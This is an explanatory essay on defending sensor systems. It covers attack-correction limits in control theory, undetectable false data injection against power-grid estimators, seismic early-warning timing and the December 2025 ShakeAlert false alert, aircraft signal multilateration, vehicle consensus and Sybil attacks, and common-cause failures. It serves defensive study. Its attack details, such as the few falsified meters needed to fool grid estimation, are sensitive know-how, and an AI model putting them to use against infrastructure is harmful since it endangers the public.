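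Combining data from different sensor types before an operator sees it can weaken the safeguard. Richter and Tom judge that China has both infrared satellites and large radars but probably does not require both to confirm an attack. Chinese military researchers have instead worked on software that merges data from several sensors into one assessment. This can be faster and cope with errors in any one sensor, but an operator who sees only a high combined score may not know whether one sensor type or two detected the missile. The evidence about China is indirect because it comes mostly from published research rather than operating rules.

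Confirmation by sensors that work on two different physical principles also depends on the target. Cruise missiles and bombers emit much weaker infrared signals than ballistic missiles, so satellites may contribute little.

### Checking one quantity against another

An infrared satellite and a radar both help determine whether a missile is coming. Sensors that measure different quantities can also check each other, as long as a model connects the quantities.

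For example, a vehicle might move along a straight track at a constant speed, with one sensor measuring its position and another its speed. If the position readings are 100 metres and then 110 metres a second later, the vehicle should be moving at 10 metres per second, which agrees with a speed reading of 10. If an attacker changes the second position to 112 metres, the positions imply a speed of 12 metres per second. This leaves a residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted from the model and the other sensors, of 2 metres per second.

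Machines that control their own motion can make stronger predictions because the computer knows which commands it has given. Xiao and colleagues describe flight controllers and similar systems that raise an alarm or switch to a safe mode when the measured response differs too much from the expected one. This requires an accurate model of the machine. A gust of wind or a slipping wheel can also cause a difference, so the alarm limit has to balance false alarms against missed attacks.

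Small errors matter most for sensors that measure a rate of change. If a system adds up speed readings to estimate its position, and each reading is 0.5 metres per second too high, the estimate is 30 metres out after a minute.

This check also cannot find some errors. If the attacker adds 50 metres to every position reading, the vehicle still appears to cover 10 metres each second. The speed readings are equally consistent with the false and true positions, because speed contains no information about where the vehicle started.

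### How many false sensors a system can correct

Control theory has an exact condition for when a set of sensors holds enough information to overcome an attack. The condition describes the system by its state, the list of numbers needed to predict what it will do next. For the vehicle these are its position and speed. In each time step the state *x* changes according to a known rule, and the sensors report a combination of state variables plus whatever the attacker adds:

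*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

Here *A* describes the motion, *C* describes what each sensor measures, and *a* is the attack. Each sensor has an entry in *a*, which is always zero if the sensor is not under attack and can take any value at any time if it is. A system is observable if, without an attack, its sensor readings over several time steps are enough to work out its state.

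Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *s*-sparse observable if it stays observable after any *s* sensors are removed. They proved that a system can always recover its true state despite *s* attacked sensors if and only if it is 2*s*-sparse observable. The theorem assumes that honest sensors have no noise and that the attacker does not move to new sensors during the period in question.

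The factor of two is needed to rule out a second explanation of the readings. Suppose two different states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that at most *s* sensors are false. Then at most 2*s* sensors are false under one explanation or the other. The remaining sensors are correct under both, so their readings would be the same in either state. Without the suspect sensors, the readings could not distinguish the two states, so the system is not 2*s*-sparse observable.

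The argument also works in reverse. Suppose two states give the same readings on all but some 2*s* sensors. When the system is in the first state, an attacker can make *s* of those 2*s* sensors report what they would report in the second. The readings then fit the second state equally well, because the other *s* sensors could be the compromised ones.

Detecting an attack requires less redundancy than correcting for it. False readings go undetected only if all the readings together fit a state other than the true one, which means the readings from the unattacked sensors must fit both states. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that a system can detect every attack on up to *s* sensors if and only if it remains observable after any *s* sensors are removed.

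Yang and Lv proved that no method can correct an attack on half or more of a set of distance sensors. The theorem shows that this limit also holds for moving systems. If three of six sensors are under attack, correcting the attack would require the system to remain observable with all six removed, which would leave no data.

### Five sensors in two combinations

The number of sensors alone is a poor measure of protection. A single position sensor makes the vehicle observable, because two readings in a row also reveal its speed, but no number of speed sensors can make it observable without a position sensor.

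A system with three position sensors and two speed sensors still has at least one position sensor after any two sensors are removed. It is therefore 2-sparse observable and can correct one false sensor. If a third speed sensor replaces one of the position sensors, the system still has five sensors, but removing the two position sensors makes the position impossible to determine. The system is then only 1-sparse observable, so it can detect one false sensor but can't always correct it.

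| | Three position, two speed | Two position, three speed |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that the system always survives | 2 | 1 |
| False sensors that it always detects | 2 | 1 |
| False sensors that it always corrects | 1 | 0 |
| Fewest false sensors that can escape detection | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the vehicle starts at 0 metres and moves at 10 metres per second. In the second combination, the uncompromised position sensor reports 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres, and the attacker makes the other report 50, 60, 70 and 80. The disagreement reveals an attack, but the speed sensors can't show which position sensor is compromised, because all three read 10 metres per second, which fits both sets of positions. In the first combination, two uncompromised position sensors would agree and so identify the third as the compromised one.

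Some attacks on the second combination can be corrected. If the false position sensor reports 0, 12, 24 and 36, its readings imply a speed of 12, which conflicts with the three speed sensors and the other position sensor. In the first combination, position sensors can likewise be used to correct a false speed reading. If one speed sensor reads 10 and the other 14, those two readings alone don't show which is false, but the positions show that the speed is 10.

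The last row of the table gives the security index, which is Lee and colleagues' term for the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must falsify to remain undetected. In the first combination, the attacker has to add 50 metres to the readings of all three position sensors. If the attacker shifts only two, the system detects the disagreement, but a designer who assumed at most one false sensor would wrongly conclude that the unaltered sensor was the false one.

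The theorem depends only on the number of sensors, but their type affects how many of them one attack can reach. If all three position sensors are GPS receivers, a single false signal may shift them together, and the attacker has reached the security index with one piece of equipment. If one is a GPS receiver, one counts wheel turns and one reads markers beside the track, the same signal shifts only the GPS reading, and the system can correct that error. Using different types of sensor makes the limit harder to reach but does not raise it.

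*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) connects these results to the codes that correct errors in digital messages. These codes make valid messages differ in many places, so a few errors cannot turn one into another. Similarly, if a system's state can still be determined after any θ sensors are removed, any two states produce different readings on at least θ + 1 sensors. The system can therefore detect up to θ false sensors and correct any number below (θ + 1)/2.

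In one example, two of five sensors are under attack and θ = 3. Two possible states give the same reading on the first sensor and different readings on the other four. After the attack, the second and third sensors match one state and the fourth and fifth match the other, so either pair could be false. Keeping the number of attacked sensors below half is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

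### Noise, computing time and false commands

Sensors are noisy, so small disagreements between them are normal. Mishra and colleagues therefore make a separate estimate from each group of sensors that could be entirely free of attack, then test whether the group's residuals over a period of time look like ordinary noise. In a simulation with ten possible groups, only the group without attacked sensors passed.

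An attacker can still hide a small falsehood in the noise, so the detection method is guaranteed to catch an attack only if it increases the error by more than a chosen amount. Lee and colleagues prove a related guarantee for noise with a known maximum. If every residual stays below the alarm level, the error in the estimate cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the noise. That multiple depends on the system and can be large if the sensors that remain after an attack determine the state only weakly.

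The number of groups to check grows quickly. With 15 sensors and five under attack, there are 3,003 groups of ten. Mishra and colleagues used a logic solver to rule out many groups at once, which made the search about ten times faster at that size. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for a vehicle with a handful of sensors, but it could matter for a large plant.

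The model's predictions also depend on knowing the correct commands. If an attacker alters the signals to the motors, the computer predicts the wrong motion and may treat a correct sensor as false. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to this case. To correct *s* false sensors and *r* false commands, a system must be able to work out its state after losing any 2*s* sensors, even when any 2*r* of its commands are unknown. The factor of two arises for the same reason, because a different set of commands could be false in each of two rival explanations.

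### False data that fit the equations of a power grid

Power grids have far more measurements than they strictly need, and their operators use the surplus to find faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that this surplus can offer little protection against an attacker who knows the grid's equations.

In the usual simplified model, the meter readings *z* depend on the state *x* through a fixed table of numbers *H*, with some random error *e*:

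*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

The state consists of the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, which engineers call buses. The difference in angle between two buses determines how much power flows along the line joining them. The operator's computer finds the state that best fits all the readings, then calculates the residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, where *x̂* is the estimated state. A large residual indicates a bad meter.

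The attacker adds a false amount to the readings. If this has the form *Hc*, where *c* is any change of state, the readings become

*z* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*.

These are precisely the readings that the meters would give if the true state were *x* + *c*. The estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The false data leave the residual unchanged however large *c* is, so lowering the alarm threshold does not help detect them.

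Suppose two meters measure the power on separate lines, 30 and 20 megawatts, and a third measures the total, 50. If an attacker raises only the first reading by 5, the lines add up to 55 while the total still reads 50. The best fit spreads the difference evenly, giving 33.3, 18.3 and 51.7, and each residual is 1.7 megawatts in size. The operator can see that something is wrong but not which meter is false. If the attacker also raises the total by 5, the readings become 35, 20 and 55, which add up, so every residual is zero.

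The number of meters an attacker needs depends on how closely *H* ties the readings together. Liu, Ning and Reiter ran simulations on standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Four false meters were enough in each grid, even the largest, which had 1,122 meters, because some buses are connected to the rest of the grid by only one line. A false angle at such a bus changes only four readings: the flow at each end of the line and the power entering or leaving the grid at each of the two buses it joins. By the same count, a bus connected to *d* neighbours by one line each requires 3*d* + 1 false meters, or 16 for five neighbours.

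The attacker must know the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines, and change all the chosen meters together. Real grids follow more complicated equations than this model, so a large false change to the readings calculated from the model may leave a visible residual. The other 1,118 meters create none of these obstacles.

Checking readings over time can reveal some attacks that a single set of readings would miss, but not all of them. Shoukry and Tabuada criticise grid methods that assume a steady state because they ignore how a system changes over time. A sudden jump of 5 megawatts, for example, might conflict with the previous minute's readings. But Lee and colleagues show that the same limit applies to systems that change over time. If the table Φ lists what each sensor would report over a series of time steps, adding a falsehood of the form Φ*c* to the readings leaves the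 residual unchanged. The constant 50-metre shift of all the vehicle's position sensors is one example.

The defence is to protect a chosen set of meters from tampering. A false change of state then goes undetected only if it leaves every protected reading the same. If the protected meters alone are enough to determine the whole state, no such change exists, and any false data on the remaining meters will either produce a residual or be too small to distinguish from ordinary noise.

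In the three-meter example, protecting only the total is not enough, because an attacker can raise one line by 5 and lower the other by 5. Protecting any two of the three meters blocks every undetectable attack. This takes at least one protected meter for each unknown in the state. The 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, since engineers measure all angles relative to one bus, so at least 299 of its 1,122 meters, or about 27 percent, need protection. The protected meters must also link all the buses together, because an attacker could shift the angles of an unlinked group without changing any protected reading.

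That is much cheaper than guarding every meter, but the mathematics holds only if the protected readings are true. The operator therefore has to keep attackers away from the meters and their wiring, as well as sign the data.

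## What does placing sensors far apart add?

Placing sensors far apart protects them as a group, whereas guarding chosen meters, as in the power grid, protects them one at a time. Most things that disturb a sensor work only at close range. A cigarette lighter under an office thermometer has no effect on a thermometer across the street, and no weather station near Charles de Gaulle airport recorded the temperature jump behind the Paris bets. A radio transmitter reaches further, but in open air its signal weakens with the square of the distance, so delivering the same signal strength to a receiver ten times as far away takes a hundred times the power.

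Distance also makes it possible to check arrival times. The fastest seismic waves, called P waves, travel through the Earth's upper crust at about 6 km per second. If two stations are 30 km apart, the wave from one earthquake can reach them at most

30 km ÷ 6 km per second = 5 seconds

apart. The gap is 5 seconds if the earthquake lies beyond one station on the line through both, and zero if it lies halfway between them. A gap of 8 seconds cannot come from a single P wave. Any gap up to 5 seconds is possible, though, so two stations alone reject very little.

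A third station can help, depending on where it stands. Suppose it stands 30 km further along the line through the first two, and all three report a wave at the same instant. No point is equally far from three points on a straight line, so the reports can't come from one earthquake unless it was so distant that the differences in arrival time were too small to measure. But if four stations stand at the corners of a square, an earthquake under the centre would reach them all at the same instant, so a malfunction that affects all four at once would pass the check.

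If the software assumes a depth, it has to work out three unknowns (two map coordinates and a starting time). Some earthquake will fit most sets of three plausible arrival times, so as a rough rule, the software needs at least four stations to detect an inconsistency.

The check is weaker against someone who falsifies data than against someone who shakes the ground, because a person who controls the data links of several stations can calculate the right delays for a fake earthquake. The attacker still has to control enough stations, since the others will record no shaking and that may reveal the fake.

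### What waiting costs

An earthquake warning has to arrive before the S waves, which do more damage than P waves and travel at about 3.5 km per second. Waiting for each additional station to confirm the earthquake leaves less time for the warning.

Take a square grid of stations 30 km apart and a shallow earthquake directly under one of them. The P wave reaches that station almost immediately, the four nearest neighbours after 5 seconds, the next four after 7.1 seconds and another four after 10 seconds. McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025), in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, put the typical delay for sending data in and alerts out at about 5 seconds. Ignoring the computer's own processing time, that leaves:

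| Stations required | Time until enough stations detect the P wave | Warning 30 km away | Warning 60 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 3.6 s | 12.1 s |
| 4 | 5 s | none | 7.1 s |
| 9 | 7.1 s | none | 5.1 s |
| 13 | 10 s | none | 2.1 s |

People need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. In this example, a 13-station rule would be very hard to fool, but almost nobody within 60 km would have time to act. Placing the stations 20 km apart would cut the wait for four of them from 5 seconds to 3.3, but it would require more stations and leave less distance between them.

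ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, requires at least four stations. It usually publishes its first alert 4 to 6 seconds after a shallow earthquake begins where stations are dense, and takes longer where they are sparse. When a real magnitude-5.7 earthquake struck east of Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024, the first message came after 16.3 seconds, according to an automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2024). By then the shaking had spread 58 km, which left about two seconds before it reached Carson City, 63 km from the epicentre.

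Faster estimates are also less accurate. For an earthquake near Prattville, California, in 2023, the first estimate was magnitude 6.4, and five seconds later it had fallen to 5.5. ShakeAlert therefore sends alerts only within 100 km for the first five seconds, then to the full area. McGuire and colleagues report that this delay kept an unnecessary emergency alert from reaching Sacramento. People near the epicentre get the early estimate because a better one would come too late for them.

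### The false alert of 4 December 2025

At 8:07 on the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude-5.9 earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City that had not happened. Its automatic summary (ShakeAlert, 2025) lists five contributing stations and predicts moderate shaking in Carson City within about seven seconds. Alerts went out through the government's Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* describes phones receiving the alerts in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away.

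Nobody has suggested an attack. But the result matched Libicki's example, and a rule requiring several separate stations did not prevent it.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) gives the fullest explanation, though USGS called the analysis preliminary. Three of the five stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth had a broken seismometer. The fifth stood in a built-up area and reacted to local noise, which is common at such sites but rarely strong enough to matter. Software safeguards against signals of this kind existed but "proved insufficient".

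A four-station rule protects well if each of the four stations would have to go wrong for a separate reason. Here one communications fault affected three stations, so either of the other two faults was enough to bring the total to four. The five stations therefore had at most three independent sources of error. Distance had kept the urban noise to one station, as it should, but it did not contain the communications fault.

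If the rule had counted all stations behind the same faulty connection as one vote, the five stations would have produced at most three votes, and the alert would have failed the test. But such a rule could also hold back real alerts in a thinly covered region, where the first stations to detect an earthquake may well share a connection. Requiring six stations would also have stopped this alert, but it would delay every real one that had to wait for a sixth.

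The software also had little data for telling a fault from a real seismic wave. Its fastest detection program can locate an earthquake from one second of data at one station and half a second at three more (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024, *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier*). An earlier version needed only 0.2 seconds from each of four stations. According to *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019), it also applied spatial limits based on how densely stations covered the region. The current program gives more weight to stations with longer recordings, so one or two of the first four can largely determine the magnitude estimate. This helps it recognise large earthquakes quickly but makes it more sensitive to an unusually strong signal at one station. The January account does not identify the station that pushed the estimate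 to 5.9 or show how well the arrival times fitted a real wave.

The five-second pause did not help either. The Bay Area is far outside the 100 km limit, so if the pause worked as designed, alerts went there only after five more seconds of data. The first, highest and final magnitude estimates in the summary are all 5.9. The pause gives the software time to correct an overestimated magnitude, but the software can reject a nonexistent earthquake only if something in the new data indicates that the earlier data were wrong.

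A second type of sensor might have done that. ShakeAlert also receives data from about 950 satellite-positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has moved and send their readings over links largely separate from those of the seismic stations. During the magnitude-7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019, the positioning data arrived on time while the seismic data were delayed. But in the version that McGuire and colleagues describe, the positioning data affect the magnitude only if the combined estimate has reached 6.0 and the estimate from the positioning data alone is at least 7.0. An event of magnitude 5.9 falls just short of the first threshold. Lowering that threshold would not be a simple fix, because smaller earthquakes often move the ground too little for the positioning stations to measure reliably.

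#### How the explanation changed

The first accounts differed from the one in January. On the day of the alert, ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that something that "wasn't an earthquake" had triggered the system, and officials said at least four stations had detected ground motion (*False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*). Jeff McGuire, the system's chief scientist, described anomalies in data from both sides of the state border and a possible failure to filter them (FOX 5 DC, *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, 2025). About a week later, attention had moved to a single station. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) quotes one scientist on a faulty power system there and another who described the transmission problems it created and said the software should have discarded the bad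 data.

These accounts may be compatible, since a power fault at one station could have disrupted the data from others. The January statement mentions the communications fault but not the power fault, so the link between them is uncertain. The early reports of ground motion are harder to reconcile with the January statement, because at most one of the five stations seems to have picked up real vibration.

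Staff on watch checked the data after the alert had gone out and quickly removed the event from the website. They could not stop the alert itself because ShakeAlert is fully automatic, and human review would use up the few seconds of warning it provides. Its operators then temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which made another false alarm less likely but left fewer stations to detect a real earthquake there. Five members of Congress wrote to USGS to ask why several stations would report shaking that had not occurred and what safeguards existed (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

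In January, USGS was still working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, and said that it had to keep detection extremely fast. A machine-learning filter for false triggers, one possible approach, had been on trial alongside the live system since April 2023, but USGS did not mention it in its January account.

Other errors followed in 2026. In March the automatic USGS detection system listed several nonexistent earthquakes in Northern California, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, but they set off no loud phone alarms (SFist, *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out*, 2026). In June an earthquake near Willits, California, was real but smaller than first estimated, and phones more than 180 miles away in Nevada received alerts. Christie Rowe, director of Nevada's seismological laboratory, said she would rather get a warning and feel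 nothing than miss one that mattered (Palma, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, 2026).

The longer record supports keeping the system fast. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that between October 2019 and September 2023 the system rated 95 events at magnitude 4.5 or more, the threshold for public alerts, and that 94 of them were real earthquakes. The system failed to produce a solution for four earthquakes of that size, all at the edge of the network, and badly misplaced three more. However, this record covers ordinary faults and noise during a period when nobody was trying to create a false earthquake.

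Nevada is also at the edge of ShakeAlert, which uses stations there but does not formally cover the state. University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) reports a plan to ask Congress for money to extend the system. More stations would shorten the wait for four reports, and a false report could be checked against more stations that had detected nothing. They would help less against a repeat of December's fault if all their data travelled over the same connection.

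### Timing an aircraft's radio signal

Radio gives a much more precise timing check. Most airliners regularly broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, and they usually get that position from satellite navigation. The standard message carries no digital signature, so someone on the ground could broadcast the position of an aircraft that does not exist. A real aircraft whose satellite receiver is under attack will also send a genuine message with a wrong position.

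Ground receivers can test both cases without relying on the content of the message. They record when the same transmission reaches each of them and use the differences to work out where it came from, a method called multilateration. If the signal reaches receivers A and B at times *t*ₐ and *t*ᵦ, and *c* is the speed of light, then

*d*ᵦ − *d*ₐ = *c*(*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ),

where *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are the distances from the transmitter to the two receivers. The moment of transmission, which nobody on the ground knows, cancels out.

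Suppose receivers A and B are 60 km apart and pick up a message that gives an aircraft's position as between them, 10 km from A and 50 km from B. Ignoring height, a signal from that position should reach B about 133 microseconds (millionths of a second) after A. If the transmitter is actually 5 km from A and 55 km from B, the gap is about 167 microseconds. Receivers that take their time from navigation satellites can keep their clocks within about 0.1 microseconds of each other, so a discrepancy of about 33 microseconds is obvious.

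Two receivers can show that a claimed position is false but can't confirm that it's true, because many positions give the same difference in distance. Finding a position takes three receivers if the height is known and four if it isn't. To correct for one false receiver, the system must still be able to find the position after losing any two receivers, by the same two-explanations argument that applies to sparse observability. That takes at least six well-placed receivers when the height is unknown.

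Receiver placement strongly affects precision. Radio travels 30 metres in 0.1 microseconds. For an aircraft directly between two receivers, a timing error of that size shifts the calculated position by about 15 metres, because each metre the aircraft moves towards one receiver changes the difference between the two path lengths by two metres. For an aircraft 300 km off to the side, the same error shifts the position by about 150 metres, and the two receivers provide almost no information about whether the aircraft is coming closer or moving away. These figures are best cases because they account only for geometry, and reflections, weak signals and overlapping transmissions add more error.

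When receivers are far apart, the absence of a signal is also informative. Receivers up to roughly 400 km away have a line of sight to an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km, whereas the horizon hides a transmitter on the ground after a few tens of kilometres. If one receiver reports a high-flying aircraft and working receivers all around it detect nothing, the aircraft probably does not exist. This check fails at low altitude, especially in mountains, because only one receiver may be able to detect a real aircraft there.

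An attacker could in principle imitate the right delays by placing a separate transmitter near each receiver, with all the transmitters closely synchronised and each too weak for the other receivers to hear, but this is far harder than sending one false message. Attacking the receivers' clocks may be easier, because a clock error of one microsecond changes a receiver's measured path length by 300 metres. If all the receivers take their time from the same satellites that the aircraft uses for navigation, the check is not fully independent of the aircraft's navigation.

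### Networks with no trusted centre

ShakeAlert and multilateration both send readings to central computers that store a list of the network's stations and their locations. Vehicles on a road meet only briefly and may have no such computer. Each vehicle must combine its own readings with those from vehicles it has no record of.

The simplest method is for each vehicle to average its estimate with those of its neighbours and repeat until all agree. A single malicious member can control the result by never changing the value it reports. Suppose three honest vehicles estimate the speed of a queue ahead at 10, 12 and 14 km/h, and a fourth always reports 50. After one round of averaging, the honest vehicles all estimate 21.5 km/h. After two rounds they estimate 28.6, and after three, 34.0. Their estimates keep rising towards 50 because the false value is counted again in every round, rather than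 once as in a single average.

A trimmed mean prevents this. If at most *F* members are malicious, each vehicle drops the *F* highest and *F* lowest values and averages the rest. In the example *F* is 1, so the vehicles drop 10 and 50 and agree on 13. A malicious value can survive the trimming only if it lies between honest values. If it is higher than every honest value, at most *F* − 1 other values can be above it, so it is among the *F* highest and the vehicle drops it. The same holds at the lower end. As with voting, this takes at least 2*F* + 1 values.

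When members communicate directly, a malicious one can also send different messages to different neighbours. Suppose A and B are honest, and C sends "ice" to A but "no ice" to B. If B reports C's message to A, A cannot determine whether C sent two different messages or B is misreporting. Without digital signatures, guaranteeing agreement between honest members despite *F* malicious ones requires at least 3*F* + 1 members in total, so four are needed to withstand one. If C signs its messages, B can forward the signed message and A can verify that it came from C.

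These bounds assume that every member hears every other. On a road, trimming can split a network that has too few links, even if every member is honest. For example, one group of vehicles may hold the value 10 and another 20, with each vehicle hearing from at most one member of the other group. A vehicle that trims one value at each end will then always discard the outsider's value, so the groups never agree. For an outside value to be sure of surviving, some vehicle must hear from at least 2*F* + 1 members of the other group, since *F* of those may be malicious and trimming may remove another *F*.

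All of this depends on knowing how many real members the group has. In a Sybil attack, one attacker with one radio pretends to be several vehicles. If six honest vehicles are nearby, seven invented ones outnumber them, and the median or trimmed mean then favours the attacker's value over theirs.

Certificates from an authority can limit the number of identities, although this brings back a trusted centre. Privacy complicates this, because an authority may give each vehicle a batch of short-lived certificates under different names to make it hard to track, and an attacker could try to use several at once. Physical checks don't depend on names. If one attacker pretends to be ten vehicles in ten places, roadside receivers that time the signals may find that they all come from one source. This works best when the vehicles are well spread out, because a timing error of 0.1 microseconds amounts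 to 30 metres, and two real cars in dense traffic may be only a few metres apart.

### Vehicles that share what they perceive

A parked lorry may hide a pedestrian from one driver while a car coming the other way can see them. That car can send other vehicles its raw laser-scanner data, a compressed description that their recognition software can use, or a list of objects with positions and speeds.

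Shared perception is hard to verify because a report is most useful when the receiving car cannot see the place in question, which is also when the car is least able to check it. A malicious member could invent a pedestrian behind a lorry to make the car brake, or falsely report that the space is empty. Only vehicles with a clear view of the spot can contradict the report. If ten cars are nearby but only two can see behind the lorry, a false report from one of those two leaves a tie.

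Where views overlap, vehicles can compare empty space as well as objects. If a laser beam from one car passed through the exact spot where another reports a pedestrian, the two reports conflict, but if the beam stopped at the lorry, it is no evidence either way. Software that counts every car that doesn't report the pedestrian as evidence against one would therefore suppress real warnings, most often when a car's view is blocked, which is when sharing is meant to help.

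The comparison also has to allow for movement and position errors. An object moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so if data from two uncompromised cars differ in age by that much, the positions they report for the object will differ by 1.5 metres unless the software corrects for it. If the software accepts differences of that size, an attacker can shift a real car's reported position by 1.5 metres without being detected. In a lane about 3.5 metres wide, that may be enough to make the car appear to drift into the next lane. A stricter limit would catch the shift but reject more genuine reports when a car's clock or estimate of its own position is slightly wrong.

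## Why do redundant sensors fail together?

The voting figures for the reactor's seismometers were calculated as if each channel fails for its own reasons. In practice, the channels can also suffer what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because of something they share, such as a power supply, a design or a maintenance crew.

### The beta-factor model

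The simplest way to include shared causes in the calculation is the beta-factor model, which safety standards such as IEC 61508 suggest using. The model assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each channel's failures hits all the channels at once, while the rest hit one channel at a time, independently. If *q* is a channel's total chance of failing, then

shared part = β*q*

independent part = (1 − β)*q*.

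Each seismometer channel had a 0.01 chance of a false alarm. If β is 0.05, the shared part is 0.0005, which leaves 0.0095 for each channel's own faults. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance that two or three channels independently give a false alarm is

3 × 0.0095² × 0.9905 + 0.0095³ = 0.00027.

Together with the shared part, the plant's chance of a false shutdown is about 0.00077. That is more than two and a half times the 0.000298 calculated without shared causes, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from a mere 5 percent of each channel's failures. More channels make the gap wider:

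| Rule | False alarm if channels are independent | False alarm if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.000298 | 0.000769 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0000099 | 0.000508 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0000003 | 0.000500 |

With β at 0.05, going from one channel to three makes false alarms 13 times rarer. Going to five removes about a third of the remaining false alarms, and going to seven removes less than 2 percent of those still left. Adding more identical channels cannot bring the chance of a false alarm below 0.0005, so voting can improve on a single channel by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here.

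Estimating β is largely a matter of judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of reactor controls, uses a method that grades a system on eight features of its design and operation. Each grade carries points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. A system with the worst grade on every feature has a β of 0.3, and one with the best grade on every feature has a β of 0.001. For the 2-of-3 seismometers, the false-alarm chance would be about 0.0031 with the worst grades and 0.0003 with the best.

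The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause always affects every channel, whereas the communications fault behind ShakeAlert's false alert affected three of the five stations. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) uses more general models, in which one shock can disable any number of components.

### Why β means little against an attacker

β describes how often accidents hit several channels at once. An attacker can look for whatever the channels share and aim at that, and for such an attack β is in effect 1. A designer might reasonably ignore a shared junction box that fails by itself once in a century, but someone who can tamper with the box does not have to wait.

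Suppose falsifying one seismometer takes an attacker a day, and falsifying the cabinet where all the signals arrive takes three days. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the quickest way to force a false shutdown is to falsify two seismometers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, falsifying enough seismometers takes three days, the same as falsifying the cabinet. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the seismometers would take four days, so the attacker would falsify the cabinet instead, and adding more seismometers would give no further protection. Only making the cabinet harder to falsify, or dividing it up, would help.

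### What supposedly separate sensors share

Sensors can share their surroundings, their design, a power supply, a clock, wiring, software and the people who maintain them. Some are easy to overlook because they don't appear on a wiring diagram.

Redundant sensors can fail together because they go through the same faulty **maintenance**. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 of XL Airways crashed near Perpignan, France, on a flight to check the aircraft before its return to its owner. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and water had entered two of its angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports the investigators' finding that the technicians had not properly protected the sensors during the rinse. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, both vanes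 stopped moving shortly after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet, where the water froze. The crew lost control and all seven people on board died.

An attacker can reach redundant sensors more directly through shared power and wiring. In a survey presented at a security conference in February 2026, Xiao and colleagues sort physical attacks on sensors by the signal that carries them: sound, laser light, radio interference through the air, and electrical interference conducted along wires. They list redundant sensors as a defence against all of these except conducted interference, because a signal on a common power or ground line can travel to every sensor connected to it. Imperfect amplifiers and converters then turn the interference into false readings, as they do with stray sound. Conducted interference also weakens little along a cable, so some of these attacks worked from more than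 10 metres away.

An attacker who can reach every sensor still does not necessarily control every reading, because they usually have to know which frequencies affect each sensor. Three identical sensors on one supply may well shift together, but three different ones would probably shift by different amounts and so disagree.

A shared clock can cause even sensors of different types to fail together. Suppose a vehicle calculates its speed from wheel turns per second and, separately, from the time it takes to travel between markers beside the track. If both calculations use a clock that runs 5 percent slow, both speeds come out about 5 percent too high. Because the two speeds agree, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

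### Lufthansa flight 1829

Surroundings and design both contributed to an incident over northern Spain on 5 November 2014. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the incident almost second by second.

The aircraft, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, had three angle-of-attack sensors of the same model. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit. The limit gets lower as the aircraft flies faster.

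The aircraft took off from Bilbao in rain at 7:48. About eight minutes later, in air at −35°C, the first sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute after that the second stuck at 4.6. Both values were plausible and did no harm at first. But as the aircraft gained speed, the angle that triggers stall protection fell, reaching 4.2 degrees by 8:03. The computers were using a false angle of 4.5. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the stall protection took effect and the nose went down.

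The co-pilot pulled the control stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending, at up to 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick all the way back, which levelled the aircraft near 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet lower than before.

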